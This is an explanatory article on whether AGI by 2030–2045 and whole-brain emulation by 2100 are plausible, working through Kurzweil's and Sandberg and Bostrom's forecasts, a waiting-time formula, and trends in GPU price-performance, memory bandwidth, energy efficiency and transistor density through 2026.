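# Are AGI by 2030 to 2045 and whole-brain emulation by 2100 realistic, given trends in computing speed?

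## What do the two forecasts say, and how does computing speed enter into them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. A whole-brain emulation (WBE) is a computer model, built from a scan of a particular brain, that reproduces the brain's workings closely enough to behave as it would. Two well-known forecasts are that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2045 and that there will be a working emulation of a human brain before 2100. Early advocates based their case for both largely on the steady fall in the price of computing, so the forecasts depend partly on how fast chips keep improving.

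### What would count as success

AGI is defined only by what a machine can do, whether or not its design imitates the brain. Forecasters use different thresholds for it. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose books made the AGI forecast famous, uses the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Whole-brain emulation is a narrower target than AGI. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) say that an emulation reproduces both a system's outward results and the internal chain of causes behind them, while a simulation reproduces only the results. They describe a series of achievements that starts with a list of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. Next come a model that shows basic brain activity such as slow-wave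 sleep, a model with the full range of human behaviour and learning, and an emulation of an individual that keeps most of that person's memories and skills. The 2100 forecast concerns the emulation of an individual. Sandberg and Bostrom leave aside whether it would be conscious or would be the same person.

Building an AGI requires some method that produces intelligence, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no clear way to measure how far off that was. Emulating a brain requires a record of its small parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but no theory of intelligence. This assumes scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, the fine workings no longer matter to the behaviour of the whole, so a modeller can replace them with something simpler. If the brain has no such level, emulation is infeasible.

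An emulation of a capable person would come close to being an AGI, because it could do that person's intellectual work. But an AGI need not resemble anyone's brain.

### Where the dates come from

Kurzweil published his timetable for human-level AI in 1999 and set it out again in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). In the book, he expected supercomputers to match the computing power of a human brain by about 2010 and personal computers to do so by about 2020. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a machine that could pass the Turing test by the end of that decade, a date he usually gives as 2029. In a Q&A about the book, he said that matching the brain would take 10^16 (ten quadrillion) calculations per second and that the power of information technology per dollar was doubling about every year.

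His other date, 2045, is for the "singularity", the point at which machines improve their own designs too fast for unaided humans to follow. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), reconstructed the calculation behind this date. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second, and the world would spend $10^12 a year on computing. That would add 10^26 calculations per second of new capacity each year, about equal to Kurzweil's figure for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all those brains. Kurzweil judged this a profound enough change to call the singularity, but not the earlier point when new machines only matched human brains. AI Impacts found no clear reason why the disruption would require a billion times the capacity.

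The same figures imply growth faster than yearly doubling. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes about thirty doublings, which means one every five or six months between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. Kurzweil expected this speed-up because he thought a technology attracts more investment as it gets cheaper. The 2030 to 2045 window for AGI begins just after his date for human-level AI and ends at his date for something far more drastic. His 2024 sequel keeps both dates, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report.

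Kurzweil was even bolder about emulation, saying in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* in 1999 that computers would be able to re-create the processes of a scanned human brain by 2029, and that this would be routine by 2040. The more cautious expectation of emulation within this century owes much to Sandberg and Bostrom's report, which resulted from a two-day specialist workshop in Oxford in May 2007. They concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century, provided that a model of the electrical behaviour of neurons is detailed enough.

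Six years later, one of them, Sandberg (2014), turned the reasoning into a probability estimate in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, using 100,000 random scenarios. In each, emulation arrives only when four conditions hold: computers can simulate a brain in sufficient detail, some project can afford them, a scanner can capture a whole human brain at that level of detail, and neuroscience can turn the scan into a running model. If emulation ever arrives, the model gives a 50% chance that it does so before 2064, a 25% chance before 2053, and a 25% chance after 2080, with roughly a 10% chance that it comes after this century. In a fifth of the scenarios, however, computers never become good enough. The estimates are also less precise than they look, because Sandberg guessed many of the inputs, as he acknowledged.

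### Units, and three rules of thumb

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The size of a computing job, such as training an AI model, is measured in FLOP. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it does per second. Kurzweil's "calculations per second" is a less precise unit, but close enough for rough estimates. Price-performance is the speed that a dollar buys, so a $1,000 computer that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s has a price-performance of 10^13 FLOP/s per dollar.

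Doubling time is how long a quantity growing at a steady rate takes to double. A doubling time of two years means growth of 41% a year, and one of five years means 15%. Some authors instead give the time for a tenfold gain, which is 3.3 times as long. Sandberg and Bostrom, for example, estimated that processing power per dollar rose tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, depending on which computers they counted. That is a doubling every 1.1 to 1.9 years.

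Three rules of thumb describe how the chip industry has kept such growth going and what it pays to do so.

- **Moore's law.** The number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on an economically made chip doubles about every two years. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, projected a doubling every year, from about 50 components per chip to 65,000 by 1975; in 1975 he slowed the rate to every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.
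- **Eroom's law.** Jack Scannell and colleagues coined the name in 2012, by spelling "Moore" backwards, for the finding that drug research produced ever fewer new drugs per dollar. By analogy, an Eroom's law for chips would mean that each further improvement takes more research than the last.
- **Rock's law.** The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. The rule bears the name of Arthur Rock, an American investor in technology companies, and some people call it Moore's second law.

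Both forecasts depend on the price-performance of computing, which rises with the transistor counts described by Moore's law only as long as extra transistors yield extra speed at a similar price. Kurzweil treated Moore's law as one episode in a longer trend, and traced price-performance back over a century.

### The waiting-time formula

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing an emulation would need, then looked for the earliest year in which a given sum would buy it, "assuming that Moore's law continues unchanged". Sandberg credits the method to the philosopher Toby Ord. Kurzweil's hardware dates follow from the same reasoning.

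Suppose that a task needs C operations per second, that the budget is B dollars, and that a dollar now buys p operations per second. The budget then buys B × p today. If price-performance doubles every D years, after t years the same budget buys B × p × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to C and solving for t gives the wait:

t = D × log₂( C / (B × p) )

The fraction C / (B × p) is the shortfall, or how many times more computing the task needs than the budget can now buy. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of times price-performance must double to close the gap. A thousandfold shortfall takes about ten doublings, so the wait is 20 years if price-performance doubles every two years and 50 years if it doubles every five.

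| Shortfall | Doublings needed | Wait if doubling takes 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3 years | 7 years | 17 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 | 20 years | 40 years | 100 years |

Kurzweil's figures from 2005 illustrate the formula. The best supercomputers then ran at about 10^14 calculations per second, a hundredth of what he thought a brain required. Closing that gap takes 6.6 doublings, so at one doubling a year, a machine of the same price would have been powerful enough in about 2012. Kurzweil expected one around 2010, and larger budgets could make up the difference.

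The wait depends on the logarithm of the shortfall, C, so getting C wrong by a factor of ten shifts the date by 3.3 doubling times, however large C is. An error in the doubling time multiplies the entire wait. A distant forecast therefore depends heavily on the pace of chip improvement, and moderate mistakes about the brain matter less than one might expect.

The same calculation in reverse gives the largest shortfall in computing that a fixed budget could make up by each deadline. In the 18 years from the start of 2027 to 2045, the computing that budget buys would grow about 500 times if it doubled every two years, but only about 12 times if it doubled every five. Over the 73 years to 2100, it would grow about a hundred billion times at the faster rate and 25,000 times at the slower. The emulation forecast therefore leaves much more room for a slowdown, though emulation may also need far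 more computing.

### Where the formula is weak

Nobody knows C for either task. Kurzweil's 10^16 estimates the computation needed to match the functions of the brain's regions, and he acknowledged estimates a hundred times lower. An AGI that works on different principles from the brain might need more or less than any of these, and better algorithms can lower the figure over time. For emulation, C depends on where scale separation occurs. Most participants in the Oxford workshop placed it between a network of simple firing neurons and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside each cell. The second would need ten million times as much processing power as the first. Covering that range would still take 23 doublings of computing speed, or 46 years at a two-year doubling time.

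The budget can also change. Sandberg and Bostrom dated their emulations for a project with $1 million to spend on computing, and calculated that $1 billion would bring the date forward by 11 or 19 years, depending on the price trend used. A budget that keeps growing has a larger effect, because its growth adds to the growth in price-performance. If price-performance doubles every two years and spending doubles every year, the computing a project can buy doubles every eight months, and a thousandfold shortfall closes in less than seven years instead of 20. Once there is no more money to increase spending, the remaining wait depends on price-performance alone.

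Enough computing power may also fail to produce the result. Kurzweil granted this in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence even more critical. He expected that software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, arguing that the resolution of brain scanning was also doubling every year. AI Impacts objected that he never compared, in years, the pace of software with the pace of hardware, so his argument does not establish that the software would be ready on time.

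In Sandberg's model, the technology most likely to arrive last depends on which historical series of computing prices is used. With one series, computing arrives last in 56% of the successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With an older series by the economist William Nordhaus, neuroscience arrives last in 51% and computing in 32%. The model therefore can't settle which is the main obstacle. But with either series, there are many scenarios in which the computers are ready before the scan or a working model of the neurons, and in those, cheaper chips would not bring the date forward.

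## How fast are processors improving now?

The waiting-time formula depends on the doubling time for computing, and published estimates of it run from under a year to about two decades, mostly because they measure different things. "Computing speed" can mean a chip's clock speed, how quickly one processor runs an ordinary program, the most operations per second a chip could do, or that peak figure per dollar or per watt. Clock speeds have hardly risen since the mid-2000s, but peak speed on the chips used for AI still doubles in less than two years.

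### Why clock speeds stalled

A processor works in steps, and its clock sets how many steps it takes per second. For decades, smaller transistors allowed a faster clock without extra heat. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, explained why with several colleagues in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it takes up for each volt applied), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage in proportion. C and V both fall to 0.7 of what they were, and the smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. It also takes up half the area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors and run 40%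 faster without getting hotter. This is Dennard scaling.

Dennard scaling ended around 2005 because the supply voltage could no longer fall. Lowering it requires lowering the threshold voltage at which a transistor switches on, but this exponentially increases the current that leaks through switched-off transistors. At a supply of around one volt, the leakage began to cancel the power saved by lowering the voltage. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink leaves the power per transistor roughly unchanged but fits twice as many transistors into each square millimetre, so the chip gives off twice as much heat per unit of area.

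Chipmakers limited the heat by holding clock speeds steady. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz (billion ticks per second) in 2004. LineShine, a Chinese machine, became the world's top-ranked supercomputer in June 2026. Its processors run at 1.55 GHz, according to TOP500 (2026), which compiles the ranking.

The speed of a single processor on ordinary programs is growing more slowly too. Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* (2017 edition) reports that speed on standard test programs grew 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year until 2011, less than 12% a year until 2015, and about 3.5% a year after that. The doubling time rose from 1.7 years to about 20.

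### How graphics processors kept improving

Each new generation of chips still had more transistors, though the transistors were not always cheaper. Designers could not use them to run one processor much faster, so they used them to do more work on each clock tick. They took this approach furthest with the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first sold for drawing images in games. NVIDIA has over 90% of the market for GPUs in data centres.

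A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers. NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, has up to 16,896 of them for 32-bit numbers. Each can do one multiplication and one addition per tick, so at just under 2 GHz the chip peaks at about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s. This design helps only with work that splits into many similar pieces, and a calculation in which every step needs the result of the previous one gains almost nothing. Modern AI suits GPUs well because most of its computation is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices.

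In 2017 NVIDIA introduced Tensor Cores, units that multiply matrices. The first version could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, in one clock cycle. According to data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the first chip with Tensor Cores, the V100, could do 3.1 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second on its ordinary units and 1.2 × 10^14 on its Tensor Cores, about four times as many.

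Shorter number formats have also made processors faster. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one and needs simpler circuits, and halving the bits usually doubles the speed. AI models still work well with the lower precision. NVIDIA built 16-bit arithmetic into its data-centre GPUs in 2016, and by 2024 its chips could work with 4-bit numbers.

Some of these gains came from sacrificing speed at high precision. The 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's best chips peaked in 2022 and has since fallen, as the company gave chip space to shorter number formats. A brain emulation is a scientific simulation, and if it needs high precision, it may benefit much less from AI chips than their advertised speeds suggest.

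NVIDIA also made its chips larger and increased their power use. A single piece of silicon was already close to the largest that chipmaking equipment can print, so the Blackwell generation of 2024 joins two pieces into one processor. The power rating of the company's top data-centre GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

### NVIDIA's chips from 2007 to 2025

The most thorough measurement of these gains comes from Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* They collected the specifications of 102 GPUs and fitted each measure to a curve of steady exponential growth:

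Y = α × e^(βt)

Here Y is the measure, such as speed, t is the year, and α and β are constants. The logarithm of Y rises in a straight line with slope β, which an ordinary regression can estimate. Yearly growth is e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. For 16-bit speed, β is about 0.48, which gives growth of 62% a year and a doubling time of 1.43 years. For 32-bit speed, growth is 51% a year and the doubling time is 1.67 years.

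The best chip of each year improved faster still, by 69% a year at 16 bits. Intel's desktop processors improved only slightly faster in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling was at its height. But GPU launch prices also rose, by about 15% a year across all the chips and 23% a year for the best ones.

Price-performance, or speed per dollar, rose 41% a year at 16 bits (annual growth in speed divided by growth in price, 1.62 / 1.15), doubling every two years. At 32 bits it rose 31% a year, doubling every two and a half years.

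The price figures are the weakest part of the data. NVIDIA usually announces no official price for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis. They also did not adjust prices for inflation. Adjusting would add two or three percentage points to the yearly gain. The speeds are theoretical maximums, at a clock rate that a chip can sustain only briefly.

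The 16-bit trend also includes two gains that chipmakers cannot repeat in the same form. Chips before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the series uses their 32-bit speed and then jumps when 16-bit hardware was introduced. It jumps again in 2017 with the matrix units. Growth since then has been slower. In Epoch AI's data, peak 16-bit speed rose about 20-fold from the V100 in 2017 to the Blackwell Ultra in 2025, or roughly 45% a year, including the gain from joining two pieces of silicon.

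### What buyers got for their money

Epoch AI looked at the chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025, because a new chip does not help buyers until they can get it in quantity. For each quarter, it divided the total performance of all the chips sold, across 24 models, by the total spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. It defined performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as progress.

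Performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years, according to the main price-performance figure in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November.

Growth was very uneven, though. Performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and a close relative, which cost close to $30,000 each. It then began doubling every year as Blackwell chips took over. The GB300, a later Blackwell model, offers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price.

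Three years of data that include one large jump are not enough to establish a trend. Between the first and last quarters, performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, or about 40% a year. That is less than the fitted 49% and almost the same as the long-run estimate for NVIDIA's chips.

The prices were also measured differently. NVIDIA's include its profit margin, while Epoch valued Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies paid their manufacturing partners. At these prices, Google's TPU v6e has nearly six times the performance per dollar of an H100, but an outside customer would probably have had to pay more for it than Google did.

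### Why other estimates differ

Epoch AI's older estimates of growth in price-performance are lower, at around 30% a year according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. For that longer series, Epoch AI divided the launch price of an eight-GPU server by eight and adjusted for inflation, so the result reflects the price-performance of new designs at launch. The sales-based figure also depends on how fast customers switch to new designs, and from late 2024 they switched to Blackwell very fast. An even earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for GPU models used in AI.

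Estimates for speed alone show a similar gap. Epoch estimates that 16-bit speed grows 36% a year, compared with 62% for NVIDIA's data-centre chips. Epoch covers chips from many manufacturers, including chips that few people bought. It also tracks ordinary arithmetic units and matrix units in separate series, so neither series includes the jump in speed from one to the other.

Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the two kinds of unit belong in one series because they compete for the same space on the chip. A single series is better for describing how much faster AI hardware has become, but using it to forecast means assuming that something as useful as the matrix unit will come along again. When Epoch AI launched its hardware database, it estimated that raw operations were growing by only about 20% a year, with matrix units and shorter number formats providing further gains.

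NVIDIA's own figures are much higher. At a trade show in 2024, the company presented a 1,000-fold gain in the peak AI performance of its GPUs over eight years, or 138% a year, which means doubling about every ten months. This growth is known as "Huang's law", after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. NVIDIA compared the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second.

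The second number also assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles peak speed when at least half of the values are zeros in a suitable pattern. At 16 bits and without sparsity, the B200 does about 2,200 trillion operations per second. That is a 116-fold gain, or 81% a year, and it is partly so large because the comparison starts just before matrix units arrived. Most of the remaining factor of nine comes from shorter numbers and sparsity. Having gone from 16 bits to 4, the numbers cannot shrink by the same factor again, so 138% a year is a poor guide to future growth.

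### Memory has lagged behind

A processor can reach its peak speed only if memory supplies data fast enough. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs grew 23% a year from 2007 to 2025, doubling every 3.4 years. Peak 16-bit speed grew faster, so each year the chips can do about a third more 16-bit operations for each byte that arrives from memory. This widening gap, which engineers call the memory wall, leaves part of the chip idle in more and more programs.

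The main remedy has been high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips next to the processor. NVIDIA introduced it in 2016, and the best bandwidth rose from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second in one generation. But this memory is expensive, and bandwidth per dollar rose only about 8% a year over the whole period, doubling every nine years. If a task were limited only by bandwidth, a thousandfold shortfall would take over 90 years to close on a fixed budget, compared with about 20 years for a task limited by 16-bit arithmetic.

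The gap may matter less in practice, because designers and programmers work around it. A 4-bit number needs a quarter of the bandwidth of a 16-bit one, and a system that links many chips can spread the data among them. An index from November 2026 in Epoch AI's research collection *AI chips* counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth from buying more chips, but the difference between them suggests that recent systems have improved faster at running agents than at arithmetic.

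### Energy efficiency and supercomputers

Energy efficiency matters because electricity costs money and a data centre can use only as many chips as it can power and cool. Jonathan Koomey, an American energy researcher, reported in 2010 that the number of computations per unit of energy had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century, a trend that became known as Koomey's law. In 2016, he and Samuel Naffziger found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. This reduced the improvement per decade from about 80-fold to about 14-fold. One cause was the end of Dennard scaling, after which shrinking transistors no longer saved as much power.

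AI chips have improved somewhat faster, thanks to matrix units and short number formats. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that energy efficiency doubles every two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per watt rose 55% a year for the best NVIDIA chip of each year.

Efficiency is lower at 64 bits. In June 2026 the most efficient supercomputer was KAIROS in Toulouse, at 73.3 billion operations per second per watt, according to NVIDIA, whose chips it uses. The H100, from the same generation as those chips, reaches up to 1,400 billion 16-bit operations per second per watt. Much of this 19-fold gap comes from the number format, and the rest from comparing a chip's theoretical peak with the measured performance of an entire machine.

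The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations using 64-bit numbers. In November 2020, TOP500 (2020) reported a combined speed of 2.43 exaflop/s for all 500 machines (1 exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s) and noted that growth was flattening. By November 2025 the total was 14.99 exaflop/s, according to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), a blog post based on the list. The total therefore grew 44% a year, doubling every 1.9 years.

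A few giant machines account for much of the increase. The slowest system on the list went from 1.32 × 10^15 to 2.57 × 10^15 FLOP/s over the same five years, a gain of 14% a year. Growth on the list had already begun to slow in 2008, which The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* attributes to the end of Dennard scaling.

The latest TOP500 list, from November 2026, includes only 27 new systems, by far the fewest ever, and the ten fastest are the same as in June (TOP500, 2026). LineShine is still first, at 2.198 exaflop/s.

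The list is a poor guide to price-performance, because a machine can move up simply by being larger. It also omits the largest AI data centres, whose owners do not submit results. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, that would be about 1,500 exaflop/s, which is not directly comparable with LineShine's measured 64-bit speed.

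### Prices rose in 2026

Epoch's data on chip purchases stop at the end of 2025, just before computing became more expensive. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A dollar therefore rented 28% less computing on the same chip in March than in October. At the 49% trend, it would take about ten months to make up for that.

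SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to surging demand for AI agents and for generated images and video. Memory was also scarce, and contract prices for two common types were on course to reach four and five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their component costs had risen, so some operators delayed or cancelled new data centres, which made rentals even scarcer.

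*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median advertised rental price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Much of that increase could be due to the addition of more powerful models to the group. Chips released from 2020 to 2023 give a cleaner comparison, and their median rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Rental prices for the oldest group fell.

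A renter may also gain little by moving to a newer chip. The cloud computing marketplace Akash Network (2026) gives median on-demand prices in August 2026 of $3.38 an hour for an H100 and $7.98 for a B300, one of the newest Blackwell models. The B300 costs 2.4 times as much to rent and has about 2.5 times the H100's peak 16-bit speed, so the two provide almost the same speed per dollar. The B300's advantage is larger for work that can use shorter numbers or its bigger memory.

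Akash also cites press reports that NVIDIA systems shipping in early 2027 will cost 15% to 17% more. Akash sells rented computing, so it has an interest in making purchases look expensive, but the SemiAnalysis figures support the same conclusion. Prices may fall quickly once the shortage ends. Until they do, the computing a fixed budget buys will grow more slowly than the chips' specifications suggest.

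### Doubling times compared

Price-performance figures are the most relevant to the waiting-time formula. The main estimates of improvement range from about 30% to 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 to 2.6 years. At those rates, closing a thousandfold shortfall on a fixed budget takes 17 to 26 years, compared with ten years at Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year.

If these rates last, a fixed budget would buy 110 to 1,300 times as much computing in 2045 as at the start of 2027. The long-run rate for 16-bit speed per dollar, 41% a year, gives about 470 times as much. This is the most reasonable single figure for AI, since it covers 18 years and several generations of chips. For work limited by memory bandwidth, the same budget would buy only about four times as much.

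| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | | | | |
| One processor, ordinary programs | 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | Hennessy and Patterson |
| One processor, ordinary programs | from 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years | Hennessy and Patterson |
| NVIDIA GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 62% | 1.4 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| NVIDIA GPUs, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 51% | 1.7 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
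| NVIDIA GPUs, 64-bit | 2008–2025 | 20% to 40%, depending on type | 3.8 to 2.1 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| AI chips from all makers, 16-bit | to 2025 | 36% | 2.3 years | Epoch AI |
| "Huang's law", mixed formats | 2016–2024 | 138% | 0.8 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Memory bandwidth, NVIDIA GPUs | 2007–2025 | 23% | 3.4 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Combined speed of the TOP500 | 2020–2025 | 44% | 1.9 years | TOP500; *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* |
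| **Per dollar** | | | | |
| NVIDIA GPUs at launch, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| NVIDIA GPUs at launch, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| AI chips actually bought | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Memory bandwidth, NVIDIA GPUs | 2007–2025 | 8% | 9 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| **Energy efficiency** | | | | |
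| Computers in general | before 2000 | 56% | 1.6 years | Koomey |
| Computers in general | after 2000 | 31% | 2.6 years | Koomey and Naffziger |
| Leading AI chips | to 2024 | 40% | 2 years | Epoch AI |

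## Does Moore's law still hold, and are transistors still getting cheaper?

For decades computing got cheaper mainly because transistors did. People now use "Moore's law" for three claims: that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling, that their density (the number per square millimetre) keeps doubling, and that the cost of each transistor keeps falling. The number per chip is still rising fast, if a package of several chips counts as one chip. Density has grown much more slowly since about 2018, and the cost of a transistor has hardly fallen since then.

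### What Moore claimed

Moore's 1965 paper was about cost. Every chip needs its own silicon and package, so putting more components on a chip spreads that expense across them. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, and beyond some size the wasted chips cost more than the sharing saves. The cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components. Moore expected that number to rise from 50 to about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much. His yearly doubling described the number of components on this most economical chip, which was smaller than the largest chip anyone could make.

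Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) worked out where the growth had come from. This time he plotted the most complex chips on sale, which is one reason people still disagree about what the law measures. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", such as removing the wasted space between components.

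Moore thought that cleverness could contribute only another factor of four. Without cleverness, the gain over 16 years was 640-fold, or one doubling every 1.7 years, which is close to the two-year rate he settled on. According to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he attributed the popular figure of 18 months to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who was describing computer performance.

### Transistors per chip

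The largest ordinary chips had about 100 billion transistors by the early 2020s, up from about 65,000 in 1975. That is 20.5 doublings in about 48 years, or one every 2.3 years, close to Moore's revised rate.

The largest area that chipmaking equipment can print at once is called a reticle. Chipmakers get past this limit by joining several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package, as in NVIDIA's Blackwell. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, now produces packages of 5.5 reticles. TSMC (2026) plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, which would hold about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of memory, and a wafer-sized system of 40 reticles for 2029. These dates can slip, since TSMC (2025) had scheduled its wafer-sized technology for 2027.

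An increase from 5.5 reticles to 14 in two years multiplies the area by 2.5, so the number of transistors per package could keep doubling every two years even if density stopped rising. 3D InCites, a trade publication on chip packaging, expects a trillion transistors in one package between 2028 and 2030. Moore also foresaw this approach in 1965, when he wrote that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller, separately packaged parts.

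Packaging small dies together instead of making one large die can also make a working transistor somewhat cheaper. If defects fall at random, with an average of one per 10 square centimetres of silicon, a die of 8 square centimetres has a 45% chance of having none (e^−0.8), and a die half that size has a 67% chance. Using two of the smaller dies therefore cuts the silicon cost per working transistor by a third. But assembly costs money, and a mistake in it can waste good dies. Most of the growth in package size comes from buying more silicon.

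### Transistors per area

Chipmakers call each generation of their technology a process node and name it after a length, such as 5 nm (nanometres, or billionths of a metre). The number is only a label. On TSMC's 5 nm node, for example, neighbouring transistor gates are 51 nm apart.

Density figures also depend on how they are calculated. In 2019 TSMC announced that its 5 nm node would fit about 1.84 times as many logic transistors (those that calculate) into a given area as its 7 nm node. Analysts used this ratio to estimate a density of 171 million per square millimetre. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* gives measurements from electron-microscope images of an Apple processor, which imply 137.6 million, or 1.52 times the 90.6 million at 7 nm. TSMC had compared versions of a whole processor core, whose layout designers can adjust, while Angstronomics applied a standard formula to the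 dimensions of the smallest logic circuits.

Transistor density has grown much more slowly since 2018 on any of the available estimates. According to TSMC, its 7 nm node had three times the logic density of its 16 nm node and arrived three years later, which is a doubling every 1.9 years. Angstronomics calculates 215 million transistors per square millimetre for the main version of 3 nm. TSMC says 2 nm, which entered volume production in 2025, is 1.2 times as dense, which would bring it to about 258 million. Density therefore doubled only every 4.6 years from 7 nm to 2 nm.

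Other estimates for 2 nm range from 236 million to 313 million, which would put the doubling time between 3.9 and 5.1 years. The lower estimate is from a Korean analyst cited in Design & Reuse's *Rapidus 2HP 2 nm Node to Match TSMC N2 on Logic Density* (2025). The higher is from the research firm TechInsights, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*.

TSMC's published plans imply even slower growth. Its 1.4 nm node, due in 2028, will have 23% higher logic density than 2 nm, and a refinement in 2029 will add 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Together they raise density by 30% in four years, a doubling time of about ten years. TSMC's separate node for AI chips, A16, should reach volume production in 2027 with 7% to 10% more transistors per area than the improved version of 2 nm. Its successor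 in 2029 should bring a larger gain, but TSMC has not published a figure.

### Why density gains have shrunk

Wiring is one obstacle to shrinking chips further. Each transistor needs metal connections, and the lowest layers of wire are harder to shrink than the transistors beneath them because very thin, closely spaced wires carry signals poorly. Between its 7 nm and 5 nm processes, TSMC reduced the spacing of its finest wires by 30%, from 40 nm to 28 nm. But the height of a standard logic circuit fell by only 12.5%, from 240 nm to 210 nm, partly because the new design added a signal wire and needed more contacts.

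The spacing between gates fell by about a tenth, so shrinkage in both dimensions together raised density 1.28-fold. The rest of the 1.52-fold gain came from needing one fewer inactive gate between neighbouring circuits. Moore would have counted this as cleverness, and designers can remove that gate only once.

Memory has been even harder to shrink. Processors store data they need quickly in SRAM, a fast memory built from transistors on the same chip. An SRAM cell, which holds one bit, took up 0.027 square micrometres at 7 nm and 0.021 at 5 nm. At 2 nm it still takes up 0.021, according to LaPedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*. TSMC fit more memory into each square millimetre by trimming the circuitry around the cells. Lammers, a chip industry journalist, gives densities of 32 million bits per square millimetre in the 5 nm generation and 38.1 million at 2 nm, a gain of only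 19% in five years.

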